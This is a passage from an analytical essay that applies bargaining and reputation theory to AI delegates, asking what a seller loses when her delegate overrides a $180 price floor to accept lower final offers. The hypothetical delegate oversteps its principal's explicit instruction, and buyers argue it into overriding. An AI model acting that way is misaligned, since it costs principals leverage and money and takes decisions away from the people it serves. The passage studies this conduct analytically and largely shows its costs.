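The delegate may be reluctant to disobey unless a lot is at stake. Schelling treated a weak commitment as one with a limited penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the commitment, the other side can see that the commitment will not hold. A delegate's reluctance works in a similar way, except that nobody is penalized when the delegate gives in. Let *k* be the gain that the seller must receive before the delegate will break its instruction. The delegate accepts any final offer of at least $100 + *k*, so the buyer offers $100 + *k* or $180, whichever is lower.

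When *k* is $20, the price is $120, and when *k* is $50, it is $150. Each extra dollar of reluctance raises the seller's price by a dollar, but the whole limit is protected only when *k* is at least $80, because the delegate then never overrides it.

The delegate's margin is also why the seller keeps any gain at all. At $110 she would be $10 better off selling, but the delegate refuses because $10 is less than its margin. If the delegate simply did what she preferred, it would accept anything above $100, and her gain would shrink to almost nothing. The margin is therefore a second strategic limit, and it works only because the delegate will not override it.

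This matters for automatic checks on AI delegates. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bargaining, suggests that guardrails might act as credible commitments if they check whether a deal is profitable. A check that only requires a sale to bring in more than $100 would allow a sale at $120, so it could commit the delegate to a minimum of $100 but not $180.

### What the buyer knows

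If the buyer does not know about the override rule and believes the limit is firm, he pays $180, and the delegate never has to decide whether to break its instruction. The rule costs the seller nothing and may help her with a different buyer who values the item at only $150. The limit keeps its full effect for as long as the buyer remains unaware of the rule. Schelling's warning about loopholes likewise applied only to those that the other side can see.

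But a buyer who knows nothing about the delegate might not assume it is firm. In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, proposers who could not see a delegate's terms expected the delegate to be soft. A buyer who thinks the same way will offer $120 even to a delegate that has never overridden an instruction.

People seem to respond to how firmly the other side has bound itself. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* reports an experiment in which responders could state a minimum acceptable offer before the proposer made one, and choose how much they would have to pay if they then accepted less. Proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when this cost was high enough to make the minimum fully credible, but fewer than 40 per cent of responders chose such a cost. Most responders kept a way out that the proposer could see, and so gave up some leverage.

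However, real people may gain less from a firm limit than backward induction predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlass and Miettinen (2025) let responders commit in advance to rejecting certain proposals. This gave responders the same incentives as proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game, but they demanded less than those proposers did. Chlass and Miettinen found this pattern consistent with reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. If the seller would have been too fair-minded to demand $180, a known override costs her less than $60.

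### Whose final offer counts

The buyer's "final" offer may be a bluff. He values the item at $200, so if the delegate turned down $120 and asked for $170, he would be better off paying than going without. His threat to walk away is no more believable in itself than the seller's threat not to sell, so a shrewd delegate might refuse the offer.

How much this helps depends on *f*, the probability the delegate assigns to the buyer meaning what he says. Suppose that a bluffing buyer would pay the full $180 after a refusal, which is the best the seller could hope for. Refusing then gives the seller an expected gain of (1 − *f*) × $80, and the delegate should accept only an offer that would gain her at least as much. The delegate also keeps to its floor of $120.

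| Chance that the offer is final | Expected gain from refusing | Lowest offer the delegate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $60 | $160 |
| 50% | $40 | $140 |
| 75% | $20 | $120 |
| 90% | $8 | $120 |

A sceptical delegate can recover much of the loss, but it holds out for the full $180 only if it is certain that the buyer is bluffing. Even these figures overstate how well the seller does, because a bluffing buyer who knows the override rule has no reason to jump to $180 after one refusal. He can offer $130 and again claim that his offer is final.

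If neither side can make a final offer that the other believes, they return to ordinary haggling. In the standard model of alternating offers, delay makes a deal worth less to both sides. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar agreed one round later. The person who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + *d*) of the gains and the other gets *d*/(1 + *d*). When *d* is 0.95, the shares are about 51 and 49 per cent.

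In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea let both sides commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the costs approach zero and the number of possible rounds grows, each side gets the share the other would have received without commitment, so patient bargainers still split the gains almost equally.

A delegate that judges every offer as the seller would can therefore expect to sell at about $150. That is better than $120, but the seller would have got $150 without any limit. The overriding delegate loses the whole $40 that an enforced minimum added in Cai and Cont's model. The seller's loss is smaller because the buyer cannot make a believable final offer, but the limit still has no commitment value.

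The buyer can make his offer final in the same ways the seller could have made her limit firm. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in arguing that each side's ability to commit depends on what it would lose by conceding. The buyer might promise publicly not to go above $120, so that paying more would embarrass him, or he might send his own delegate with instructions that nobody can change in time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that caps on the number of negotiating rounds could also act as commitment devices. Once a buyer's AI delegate has used its last round, it cannot improve its offer even if the buyer wants it to.

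Under the override rule, only the buyer can still use these methods. Schelling also considered a version of his "cross my heart" society in which the words bind only certain people, whom everyone can identify. If the words bind the buyer but not the seller, the buyer's $16,000 is final, while everyone understands that the seller's $19,000 is only "bargaining". A delegate known to override is in that seller's position whenever the buyer can bind himself.

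A rigid delegate does not need to judge whether the buyer is bluffing, because it refuses $120 either way. A buyer who knows this gains nothing by bluffing. Schelling thought genuine obstinacy or disbelief might be the best defence against a threat, because it is more convincing than pretence. But if the other side is not convinced and commits to the threat anyway, both sides lose.

Schelling gave an example of this contest in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Striking railway workers in Japan had stopped trains by sitting on the tracks. Schelling wrote that the driver's weakness was his ability to stop the train faster than the strikers could get out of its way. The driver could overcome this by setting the train to move slowly, climbing down in plain view and getting back on further along. The strikers could answer by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but they would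 have to let the driver know before he climbed down.

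## How much leverage survives when the override is uncertain

A buyer who is sure the delegate will override its $180 limit offers $120, and the seller gains nothing from stating the limit. Few buyers will be that sure. They may know that delegates of this kind sometimes disobey, but not whether this one will.

Let *q* be the probability that the delegate follows the override rule and accepts any final offer of $120 or more. With probability 1 − *q*, it keeps to the limit. The buyer and the seller both know *q*, but the buyer cannot tell in advance whether the delegate will follow the override rule. He makes one offer, and the delegate correctly believes that it is final.

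### When the buyer tests the limit

If the buyer offers $180, the delegate accepts whether or not it is willing to override its instructions, and the buyer gains $20. If he offers $120, he gains $80 when the delegate overrides and nothing when it does not, for an average of $80*q*. An offer of $150 would cost him more than $120 and be no more likely to succeed. He therefore offers $120 only if 80*q* is more than 20, or *q* is above 0.25.

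A small chance of an override does not destroy the commitment value of delegation. If the delegate would override one time in five, a test is worth only $16 to the buyer, so he pays $180 and the seller loses nothing.

By the same comparison, a buyer will meet a limit of *L* as long as his gain, 200 − *L*, is at least 80*q*. The highest limit that will hold is therefore *L* = 200 − 80*q*.

| Chance of override (*q*) | Highest limit that holds | Seller's gain at that limit | Seller's expected gain if the limit stays at $180 |
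|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $192 | $92 | $80 |
| 25% | $180 | $80 | $80 |
| 30% | $176 | $76 | $6 |
| 50% | $160 | $60 | $10 |
| 75% | $140 | $40 | $15 |
| 100% | $120 | $20 | $20 |

A seller who knows *q* can keep part of her leverage by setting her limit to suit it. Each extra ten percentage points of *q* costs her $8. If the delegate overrides half the time, she can still sell for $160, $40 more than if the override were certain.

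### Why an occasional override can be worse than a certain one

The last column of the table shows what happens if she leaves the limit at $180. When *q* is 0.3, a test is worth $24 to the buyer, so he offers $120. The delegate refuses seven times in ten, and there is no sale. The seller gains $20 the other three times, so her expected gain is $6. A delegate certain to override would have earned her $20.

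The buyer makes the same low offer in both cases, but the unreliable delegate usually turns it down. These refusals don't deter the buyer from making the low offer, so they only lose the sale. The two sides together get an average of $30 out of a possible $100.

The seller could have avoided this by lowering her limit to $176, which the buyer would have met. Asking for $4 too much costs her $70. Her gain also falls suddenly as the buyer's estimate of the chance of an override rises. If he puts it at 24 per cent, she gains $80, but at 26 per cent she expects about $5.

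In practice she may not know what the buyer believes. Suppose she considers every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely, while the buyer knows the true one. Her best limit is then about $156, which gives her an expected gain of about $38, compared with $29 if she insists on $180. Like Cai and Cont's seller, she accepts losing some sales to get a better price on the rest.

### When the buyer can try again

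If the buyer can make only one offer, testing the delegate with a low one is risky because he loses the item if it refuses. Suppose he can make a second offer, but the delay reduces his gain from it by 10 per cent. If the delegate refuses $120, the buyer learns that it keeps to the limit. He then offers $180 and gains $18 instead of $20.

Starting with $120 is now worth 80*q* + 18 × (1 − *q*) to the buyer, or 18 + 62*q*, which is more than $20 whenever *q* is above about 0.03. He therefore now gains by testing a delegate that would override one time in twenty, which he did not when he had only one offer.

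But each test costs the seller much less, because a refusal no longer ends the talks. When *q* is 0.3 and delay costs her nothing, her expected gain is 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $80 = $62. The test therefore costs her $18, compared with $74 when the buyer had only one offer. She also has less reason to lower her limit. To stop the buyer from testing, she would have to lower it to about $135, which would leave her a gain of only $35, so she does better to keep it at $180 and let him test.

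This calculation assumes that an overriding delegate wrongly believes the first offer is final. A delegate that knew $180 was coming would refuse $120 and wait. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describes the same problem for a seller who cannot commit to a price. Buyers who expect a later cut do not buy at the first price, even if the item is worth more than that to them.

If *q* is below 0.25 and the delegate recognizes the bluff, the $180 limit holds again. The delegate refuses $120 whether or not it is willing to override, so the buyer learns nothing from the refusal. His second offer really is final, and with *q* this low, his best choice is $180, so he has no reason to start at $120. Much of the damage from a rare override therefore depends on the delegate believing the bluff.

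A first offer can be final in effect even when nothing prevents another. Fanning (2022) reports a result by Board and Pycia (2014) about a seller who names prices to a buyer with a worthwhile alternative. The seller can act as if committed to his first price, because the buyer either accepts it or leaves. Similarly, if the buyer makes the offers and a delegate is selling, the delegate may have good reason to treat the first offer as the only one when another customer is waiting.

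### Delegates that pretend to be firm

A delegate that is willing to override could also refuse $120 in the hope that the buyer will mistake it for one that never overrides. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) surveys research on this kind of pretence. Much of it builds on a model by Myerson (1991), in which two people take turns making offers with no last round. One of them has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning she always demands the same share and never accepts less. If both are patient, she can get nearly all of that share even when she is only pretending to be stubborn.

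A buyer who holds out against a demand for $180 must think there is a fair chance that the delegate will soon give in. Each time it doesn't, he has more reason to believe that it never will, until he is convinced and pays. If offers can follow each other quickly, he foresees this and pays almost at once.

In the one-offer model, where the buyer makes a single final offer, a seller with a $180 limit expects $18 if nine delegates in ten would override. In Myerson's model, she can get nearly $80 even if there is only a small chance that the delegate is really firm. But the buyer in that model cannot make a final offer, and the flexible delegate is clever enough to keep refusing.

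Myerson's model also rules out a stubborn buyer. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) allowed for stubbornness on both sides. Their stubborn bargainer accepts any offer that meets a fixed demand and refuses all others, as a delegate with a firm limit does. Bargainers who aren't stubborn choose a stubborn demand to imitate, and each side then waits for the other to give in.

Suppose that stubborn delegates hold out for $180 and stubborn buyers for $120, and that each day of delay costs each side 3 per cent of whatever it eventually gains. The seller's delegate would gain $20 by giving in now, so waiting a day costs her 60 cents. She would gain $60 more if the buyer gave in instead, so a 1 per cent chance that he gives in that day is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. The buyer faces the same calculation, so in equilibrium each side gives in at a rate of about 1 per cent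 a day.

Only pretenders ever give in, so both sides look more stubborn as the days pass. Abreu and Gul showed that both must become fully convincing at the same moment. The side that would otherwise take longer has to make up the difference by sometimes giving in at the very start. Their formulas give these results for a seller whose delegate is only pretending:

| Delegate's demand | Chance that the delegate is really stubborn | Chance that the buyer is really stubborn | Chance that a pretending or stubborn buyer gives in at once | Seller's expected gain |
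|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | 10% | 1% | 90% | $74 |
| $180 | 10% | 10% | 0% | $20 |
| $160 | 10% | 10% | 68% | $47 |

A 10 per cent chance that the delegate is really firm is worth a great deal to the seller if the buyer is very unlikely to be stubborn, but no more than accepting $120 at the start if the buyer is also 10 per cent likely to be stubborn. In the second case, each side expects to gain $20, and delay wastes the other $60. The seller does better with a lower demand of $160, because the buyer loses less by giving in and the delegate's firmness becomes convincing sooner.

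If real stubbornness becomes extremely rare on both sides, and stubborn people make a wide enough variety of demands, the split of the gains depends only on patience. Abreu and Gul found that two equally patient sides then split the gains about equally, so the seller is back at $150, the price she would have got by ordinary haggling.

A version by Kambe (1999), which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, is closer to the way a principal sets a limit. Each side chooses its demand before learning whether it is stuck with it. In equilibrium, they choose exactly compatible demands and agree immediately. If the seller has a 10 per cent chance of being stuck, the buyer has a 1 per cent chance, and they are equally patient, the price is about $167.

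These predictions require the buyer to work out how the seller will behave in equilibrium. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asked what a bargainer can guarantee herself if she knows only that the other side is rational. If she has probability *z* of becoming committed to the position she announces, she can guarantee herself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*) of the gains, where ln is the natural logarithm. A chance of 1 in 10 guarantees 30 per cent, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 still guarantees 13 per cent. In the running example, those shares give the seller prices of about $130 and $113. To secure this guarantee, she has to raise her demand over time to make up for the delay.

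### Whether an overriding delegate can use a reputation

All of these models assume that a flexible bargainer is willing to bluff. A delegate that follows the override rule accepts $120 as soon as it believes the offer is final, which reveals that it is flexible. To benefit from a reputation for firmness, it would have to turn down offers that it thinks the seller would want to accept, and risk losing the sale.

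Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a caveat from Wolitzky (2011). Some bargainers may claim to be stubborn and act that way for a long time before giving in. If the buyer thinks they are more common than bargainers who never give in, he will wait. A delegate that defends $180 until the last moment and then concedes to save the sale closely resembles them. Its long resistance does not persuade a buyer who knows that most such delegates eventually concede.

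The buyer's alternatives also limit the seller's leverage. If he can get a similar item elsewhere for $170, convincing him that the delegate will never go below $180 only makes him leave. Compte and Jehiel (2002) studied the case in which both sides would rather leave than accept a stubborn opponent's terms. Neither side then has any reason to pretend to be stubborn, and they agree at once on the terms they would have reached if nobody could be stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky think alternatives undermine leverage most when the only stubborn demands are a few aggressive ones. A seller who has picked a high strategic limit may be in that position.

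People do seem to understand the value of pretending to be inflexible. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, subjects did not know whether they faced another person or a computer that never moved from a fixed demand. They made the computer's demand more often than subjects who knew they were always facing a person. Many still asked for an equal split, and agreement took longer than the theory predicts. A seller who relies on her delegate's reputation should therefore expect more delay than in the models.

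### Weak attempts at commitment

People often state limits that hardly anyone expects them to keep. In May 2015, the Greek prime minister Alexis Tsipras said there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour issues in talks with its creditors. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of his "red lines". Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* tries to explain why anyone would make such an announcement.

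In Tatur's model, each side names a price before the talks and tries to commit to it. The attempt usually fails. The other side can see the attempt but cannot see whether it worked. If the seller's price is above the buyer's, anyone who is still free to move must choose between insisting and compromising:

- If both compromise, they settle at a price between the two.
- If only one insists, that side gets its price.
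- If both insist, there is no sale.

Suppose the buyer has named $150, the seller has named $154, and there is a 5 per cent chance that she cannot retreat. He expects her to compromise if she can, and if both compromise they settle at $152. If he insists on $150, he gains $50 if she can retreat and nothing if she cannot, for an expected gain of $47.50. If he compromises, he pays $152 if she can retreat and $154 if she cannot, for an expected gain of $47.90. He therefore compromises, so even a weak commitment lets her ask for slightly more than he has offered.

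The buyer can put the same pressure on the seller. If both have a 5 per cent chance of being stuck, the model's equilibrium conditions give an asking price of $152.50 and an offer of $147.50, and they nearly always settle at $150. Tatur found that when both chances are very small, their ratio determines the price. If the seller is three times as likely as the buyer to be stuck, the price approaches $175. If only the seller can be stuck, then under a further technical assumption both sides name $200, the best price for her.

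Tatur points out that Kambe's model leads to a different result. Being three times as likely as the other side to be stubborn makes no difference in that model once stubbornness is rare enough, because bargaining strength depends on the logarithms of the two sides' chances of being stubborn. Equally patient sides would settle at about $150. The value of a slightly firmer delegate therefore depends on whether the two sides choose quickly between insisting and compromising or hold out against each other over time.

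In Tatur's model, a delegate's skill at haggling can also unexpectedly lower the seller's price. Suppose the seller's delegate can usually get a compromise three quarters of the way towards her price. The buyer then gains less from compromising and is readier to insist, so the seller has to open with a lower price. If the two sides are equally likely to be stuck and both chances are very small, the price approaches $125 instead of $150.

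An overriding delegate's limit resembles one of these weak commitments, since the delegate is sometimes firm and usually is not, but it differs in what happens when the buyer names too low a price. The equilibrium in Tatur's model depends on a seller who is free to move insisting on her own price in that case. The buyer expects this, so he does not go so low. A delegate that will accept $120 to save the sale never insists in this way. If the buyer knows that, he can name $120 and stand by it, and the seller loses the protection she has in the model.

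### Contracts that can be renegotiated

Gerratana and Koçkesen showed that a renegotiable contract can keep its commitment value if the principal cannot see the counterparty's offer and so distrusts her delegate's request for new terms.

This can preserve a lot of leverage. In their later paper, Gerratana and Koçkesen show that in an ultimatum game with a fixed set of possible offers, every offer can occur in some equilibrium with a contract of this kind. That includes offers very favourable to the responder, but also the lowest offer. A renegotiable contract can therefore have commitment value, but this is not guaranteed.

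It also fails in some games that look similar. Suppose two firms choose between standards A and B, one after the other. If both choose A, the first firm gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The second firm would like to send a delegate who will choose B whatever the first firm does, so that the first firm has to choose B too.

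Suppose the delegate collects the second firm's payoff and owes the firm 2 for choosing B. If the first firm chooses A anyway, a delegate who chooses B collects nothing and still owes 2. He can instead offer to pay the second firm 2.5 whichever standard he chooses. The firm accepts without needing to know what the first firm did, because it would otherwise expect 2. The delegate then chooses A and collects 1, so his net loss is 1.5 instead of 2. The first firm foresees this and chooses A.

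Unlike the principal in the bargaining game, the second firm has no reason to distrust this proposal. But other obstacles can also keep a contract in force. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a model by Dewatripont (1988) in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to discourage a competitor from entering its market. The contract may still keep the competitor out even though the union can offer new terms after entry, because by then the firm has information that the union lacks.

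In the running example, the seller's distrust could matter only if her delegate needed her permission to accept $120. Then *q* would be the chance that she gave it. If she suspected the delegate of hiding a better offer, she might always refuse, making *q* zero. If she trusted it to report the buyer's offer honestly, she would know that refusing cost her $20 and would probably agree. A delegate that is honest with her and wants only what she wants would therefore remove the suspicion that keeps the limit credible in Gerratana and Koçkesen's model.

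## Why one better deal can mean worse terms across many

Suppose the seller now has a hundred identical items instead of one. Each is worth $100 to her, and her delegate sells them one at a time to a hundred buyers. Seventy of the buyers value an item at $200 and thirty at $150. The delegate cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart, and its instruction is still to accept nothing under $180.

### A hundred buyers

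If every buyer believes the limit is firm, the seventy high-value buyers pay $180 and the seller gains 70 × $80 = $5,600. The other thirty value the item at only $150, so they do not buy.

Suppose the delegate follows the override rule but none of the buyers know it. The high-value buyers still pay $180. The low-value buyers have nothing to lose by making one last offer, so assume each offers $120. The delegate accepts. Each of these thirty overrides makes the seller $20 better off, which adds $600 and brings her total gain to $6,200.

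A high-value buyer who knows about the rule also makes a final offer of $120, and the delegate accepts because it cannot distinguish him from someone who would never pay $180. If he had not known about it, he would have paid $180, so his knowledge costs the seller $60.

| Delegate and buyers | Sales at $180 | Sales at $120 | Seller's total gain | Gain from overrides, judged one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
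| Firm limit | 70 | 0 | $5,600 | $0 |
| Override, no buyer knows | 70 | 30 | $6,200 | $600 |
| Override, 10 high-value buyers know | 60 | 40 | $5,600 | $800 |
| Override, 20 high-value buyers know | 50 | 50 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Override, all buyers know | 0 | 100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The override gains $20 on each of the thirty extra sales and loses $60 on each high-value buyer who learns of it. It therefore breaks even when (30 × $20) / $60 = 10 of the seventy high-value buyers know, and loses money if more do. Word could easily spread that far. If each low-value buyer told a different high-value buyer what he had paid, thirty would know and the seller's total gain would fall to $4,400.

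The result depends on how many of the hundred buyers are high-value. When everyone knows about the override, the seller gains $20 from every buyer. With a firm $180 limit, she gains $80 from each high-value buyer and nothing from the rest. If fewer than 25 buyers were high-value, she would gain more from even a fully known override than from the $180 limit, though she might do better still by lowering the limit.

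### Why deal-by-deal scores miss the loss

The obvious way to judge an override is to compare the seller's result with what she would have gained if the delegate had refused. The last column of the table totals these differences. As the news spreads, this total rises from $600 to $2,000, while her actual gain falls from $6,200 to $2,000. Each new override does save a sale that the delegate would otherwise have lost at that moment. But the seller earns less on sales that would have gone through at $180 without any override, and the total omits this loss because it compares each override only with a refusal.

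The seller can also lose money through a delegate that never overrides her instructions. Suppose she switches to such a delegate after news of an earlier override has spread. High-value buyers who expect another override make final offers of $120, the new delegate refuses, and she loses $80 on each. Anyone who judged each bargain separately would blame the new delegate for turning down $120.

A randomised trial can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the seller lets her delegate override in half of the hundred bargains, chosen at random, and the buyers know this but not which half they are in. A 50 per cent chance of an override makes testing the limit worthwhile, so every buyer makes a final offer of $120. The bargains with overrides earn her $1,000 in total and the others earn nothing. She would conclude that overriding is better, although a firm limit in all hundred bargains would have earned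 her $5,600 and overriding in all of them only $2,000.

To measure the effect properly, she would have to compare whole groups of buyers, one dealing only with delegates that override instructions and another only with delegates that do not. The groups would have to be kept from sharing news, and buyers in each would need time to learn what kind of delegate they faced. She would then compare her total gain from each group, counting every lost sale as zero.

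Total earnings alone could still mislead the seller. In the table, she earns $5,600 both with a firm limit and with an override that ten high-value buyers know about, but in the second case she will lose more as the news spreads. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment with humans, language models and programs that calculate their moves from probabilities. The programs often rejected offers and the language models accepted most of them, but such differences could disappear in the overall results. The seller should also record what buyers offer, since a fall in high-value buyers' offers would be the first sign of damage.

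Existing tests of AI delegates do not settle whether overriding instructions in one deal worsens the terms of later ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes a comparison with a theoretical equilibrium that can show when a delegate creates value, transfers it to the counterparty or destroys it. That comparison could detect the $60 that an informed buyer keeps, but tracing the loss to an earlier override would require linking one bargain to another. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI advisers, coaches and delegates in a bargaining game, notes that experimental data are still scarce for settings where one person's use of AI changes what others stand to gain.

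### Reputation across bargains

Schelling described how a bargainer can use other negotiations as a commitment. A union that deals with many plants can make sure everyone notices if it concedes at one. Conceding there would then weaken its position at the rest, which makes its refusal believable. He saw the same tactic in the excuse "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else". A management with one plant and one union has no other negotiations to point to, so the union has the advantage.

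The seller with a hundred buyers is in the same position as the union. Refusing a final offer of $120 costs her $20. But if she accepts and the next buyer learns of the override, she can expect to gain only $20 from him, compared with an average of $56 under a firm limit. That $36 loss exceeds the $20 cost of refusing, so refusal is worthwhile even if only one later buyer would learn of the override.

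Schelling thought that a bargainer's reputation might depend less on the outcome than on how firmly he kept to his initial position. If so, accepting $170 could do almost as much damage as accepting $120. He also warned that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of any new one, so the seller could not repair the damage just by announcing another limit.

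People therefore look for an excuse when they concede. A union that has demanded a certain wage might take part of it in fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. This hides the size of the concession, but like any visible loophole, it weakens the commitment.

### The chain-store problem

Reputation is harder to explain when everyone knows how many bargains there will be. The hundredth buyer is the last, so the seller has no later sales to protect, and a delegate willing to override instructions will accept his $120. Refusing the ninety-ninth buyer would not change this, so the delegate has no reason to refuse him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier buyer, back to the first.

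In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) illustrated this problem with a chain that has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A rival who stays out earns 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

The chain would earn 40 by sharing every market and 85 by fighting the first three rivals and deterring the other seventeen, so fighting early seems sensible. But the chain has no reason to fight the twentieth rival, and by backward induction it shares every market from the first town onwards. Selten did not expect well-informed people to behave this way. He thought explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality, and he cautioned that the story was not a model of a real situation.

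In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) explained this with rational players. They assumed that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. Even a chain that dislikes them then has a reason to fight, because sharing one market would reveal its preference and bring in every later rival. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance keeps rivals out as long as more than ten are still to come.

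Their formula applies to the seller's case if every buyer values the item at $200 and makes one final offer after seeing how earlier buyers fared. Offering $120 corresponds to opening a shop. If *n* buyers remain, including the current one, he pays $180 if he thinks the chance that the delegate is truly firm is greater than 0.75 to the power *n*. For the last buyer, this matches the single-offer threshold of a 25 per cent chance of an override. The required chance of firmness falls quickly when more buyers are still to come. A 10 per cent chance protects the limit while at least 9 buyers remain, and a 1 per cent chance does so while at least 17 remain.

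With seventy such buyers and a 1 per cent chance that the delegate is firm, the first 54 would pay $180. Suppose the first buyer offered $120 anyway and the delegate accepted. The seller would gain $20 on that sale, but every later buyer would know that the delegate was not firm. The next 53 would otherwise have paid $180, so the concession would cost her at least 53 × $60 = $3,180.

As with a single buyer, this protection works only if a flexible delegate is willing to bluff. A flexible delegate that follows the override rule gives in the first time a buyer tests it, so a 1 per cent chance of facing a firm one will not stop buyers from testing.

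Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the established firm may follow a simple rule, either to fight everyone or to share with everyone, instead of choosing afresh each time. Fighting an early rival can then be profitable even if it is "costly when viewed in isolation".

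Even a tiny doubt can be enough to deter rivals. Milgrom and Roberts considered rivals whose other opportunities are worth at least three quarters of what they would earn by entering unopposed. If these rivals see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm follows an always-fight rule, at most four of them will ever challenge a firm that always fights. If they see a one-in-a-billion chance, at most 14 will. These limits do not depend on the number of markets.

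One weakness of the Kreps and Wilson model is that a single concession ruins a reputation completely. They acknowledged this and observed that reputation seems to be more powerful when it is more fragile. A real buyer might treat one override as an exception. The seller would then lose less from it, so buyers would have less reason to believe her limit.

Kreps and Wilson also noted, crediting Milgrom, that reputation can survive even if every rival knows the chain dislikes fighting, because each may still expect it to fight to impress others who might not know. Selten's result requires common knowledge, meaning everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An AI developer that published an override rule for its model would come close to creating common knowledge that the model gives way.

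### When many principals use the same model

A chain that concedes in one town bears the cost itself in the others. With AI delegates, one person can gain while others lose. Suppose the hundred items belong to a hundred sellers who have never met, and all of their delegates run on the same AI model. Thirty of the sellers meet low-value buyers and gain $20 each from overrides. If every buyer learns that the model makes these overrides, the other seventy sellers lose $60 each. The group gains $600 and loses $4,200, but a seller with only one item has no financial reason to care how her override affects other sellers' prices.

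A willingness to override instructions would spread across many transactions, and could affect sellers whose own delegates had never faced an offer below the limit. This is an inference from the reputation models, in which each reputation belongs to a single firm. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* makes a related point about companies that automate their dealings with suppliers, where both gains and systematic errors can spread in the same way.

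How much it affects them depends on what one seller's delegate reveals about another's. The rivals in Milgrom and Roberts's model learn from the past because they suspect the firm repeats its behaviour in similar circumstances. Buyers have good reason to expect this of two delegates running on the same language model, if they can recognise it. However, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites a finding by Imas et al. (2025) that the outcomes of delegated bargaining still vary substantially between principals. A buyer who got an item for $120 from one seller's delegate might therefore not get that price from a seller who gave firmer instructions. But firmer instructions will not deter him much if he believes the language model decides when to set them aside.

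A shared model could also help sellers who have no reputation of their own. Schelling imagined institutions that would buy royalty rights from a bargainer on terms that meant he could afford only one deal. The other side would want the institution to give up its royalty, but nobody could persuade it to make an exception, because the institution's success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. An AI model known never to override instructions could give a similar commitment to someone selling a single item. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often, which suggests that a reputation for firmness would be most valuable for a widely used model, and a known override most damaging.

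The buyers may share a model too. If both sides then have reputations to protect, Kreps and Wilson's analysis leads to the same kind of waiting contest as Abreu and Gul's. When only one side expects many more bargains, the other has little reason to hold out for long. A model that sticks to its instructions would therefore give a seller the greatest advantage over buyers who bargain only once and for themselves.

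### Private bargains that happen once

Many bargains do not affect the bargainer's reputation. Someone may sell only one house in her life and keep the price private. Schelling recognised that a bargainer can pledge a reputation only if others will learn both the initial offer and the final outcome. Milgrom and Roberts likewise thought that reputations depend on either repeated dealings between the same people or a way to observe dealings with others. If nobody will hear that the delegate accepted $120, accepting it cannot lower the price in any later sale.

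However, a buyer who can predict an override does not need a record of past ones. In the original one-item example, the buyer offered $120 because he knew how the delegate would decide. A hundred buyers who never speak to each other will do the same if each works out that a delegate devoted to its principal's interests would rather take $120 than lose the sale. The seller then gains $2,000 instead of $5,600.

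Privacy can make this worse because it also hides refusals. If buyers expect delegates to give in, as Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers did, a seller whose delegate holds firm could correct that expectation over many public sales, but not in one private sale.

If the buyer can neither predict an override nor learn of one afterwards, the seller keeps the benefit shown in the table for a secret override. If he can predict it, she has already lost $60 when he makes his final offer of $120. Refusing that offer in a private sale will not recover the $60 and can only cost her another $20.

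## How counterparties learn of an override and invite it

A buyer can predict an override only if he knows something about how the delegate decides. He might read the developer's published rules for the model, practise on a copy of it, or recognise its way of bargaining. He can also try to talk the delegate into an override, which should be easier if the delegate weighs reasons than if it only compares numbers.

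### Published rules of conduct

Some AI developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, attend to the goals behind them, and stay within what the user has authorised. It also wants Claude to voice any disagreement but leave the decision to the user. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks its models to follow explicit instructions and act on what a user evidently means, without overstepping.

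Neither set of rules gives a delegate clear permission to sell at $150 after the seller has said to take nothing under $180. On the natural reading of both, the delegate should tell her about the offer and let her choose. A delegate that cannot reach her, like those in Anthropic's Project Deal, cannot do that. A buyer can also learn from the rules that the model looks past the wording of an instruction to its purpose, and can build an argument on that. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions from anyone it is not working for as information, not as orders. So the buyer cannot order the seller's delegate to accept $150, but he can supply information that makes it seem she would want to accept.

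Publishing a delegate's aims can change how people treat it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites an experiment by Erlei (2025) in which human experts served consumers. Experts who cared about others outcompeted self-interested ones by delegating to a language model with a transparent, written objective. Without that transparency, consumers trusted the model less than they trusted a human expert.

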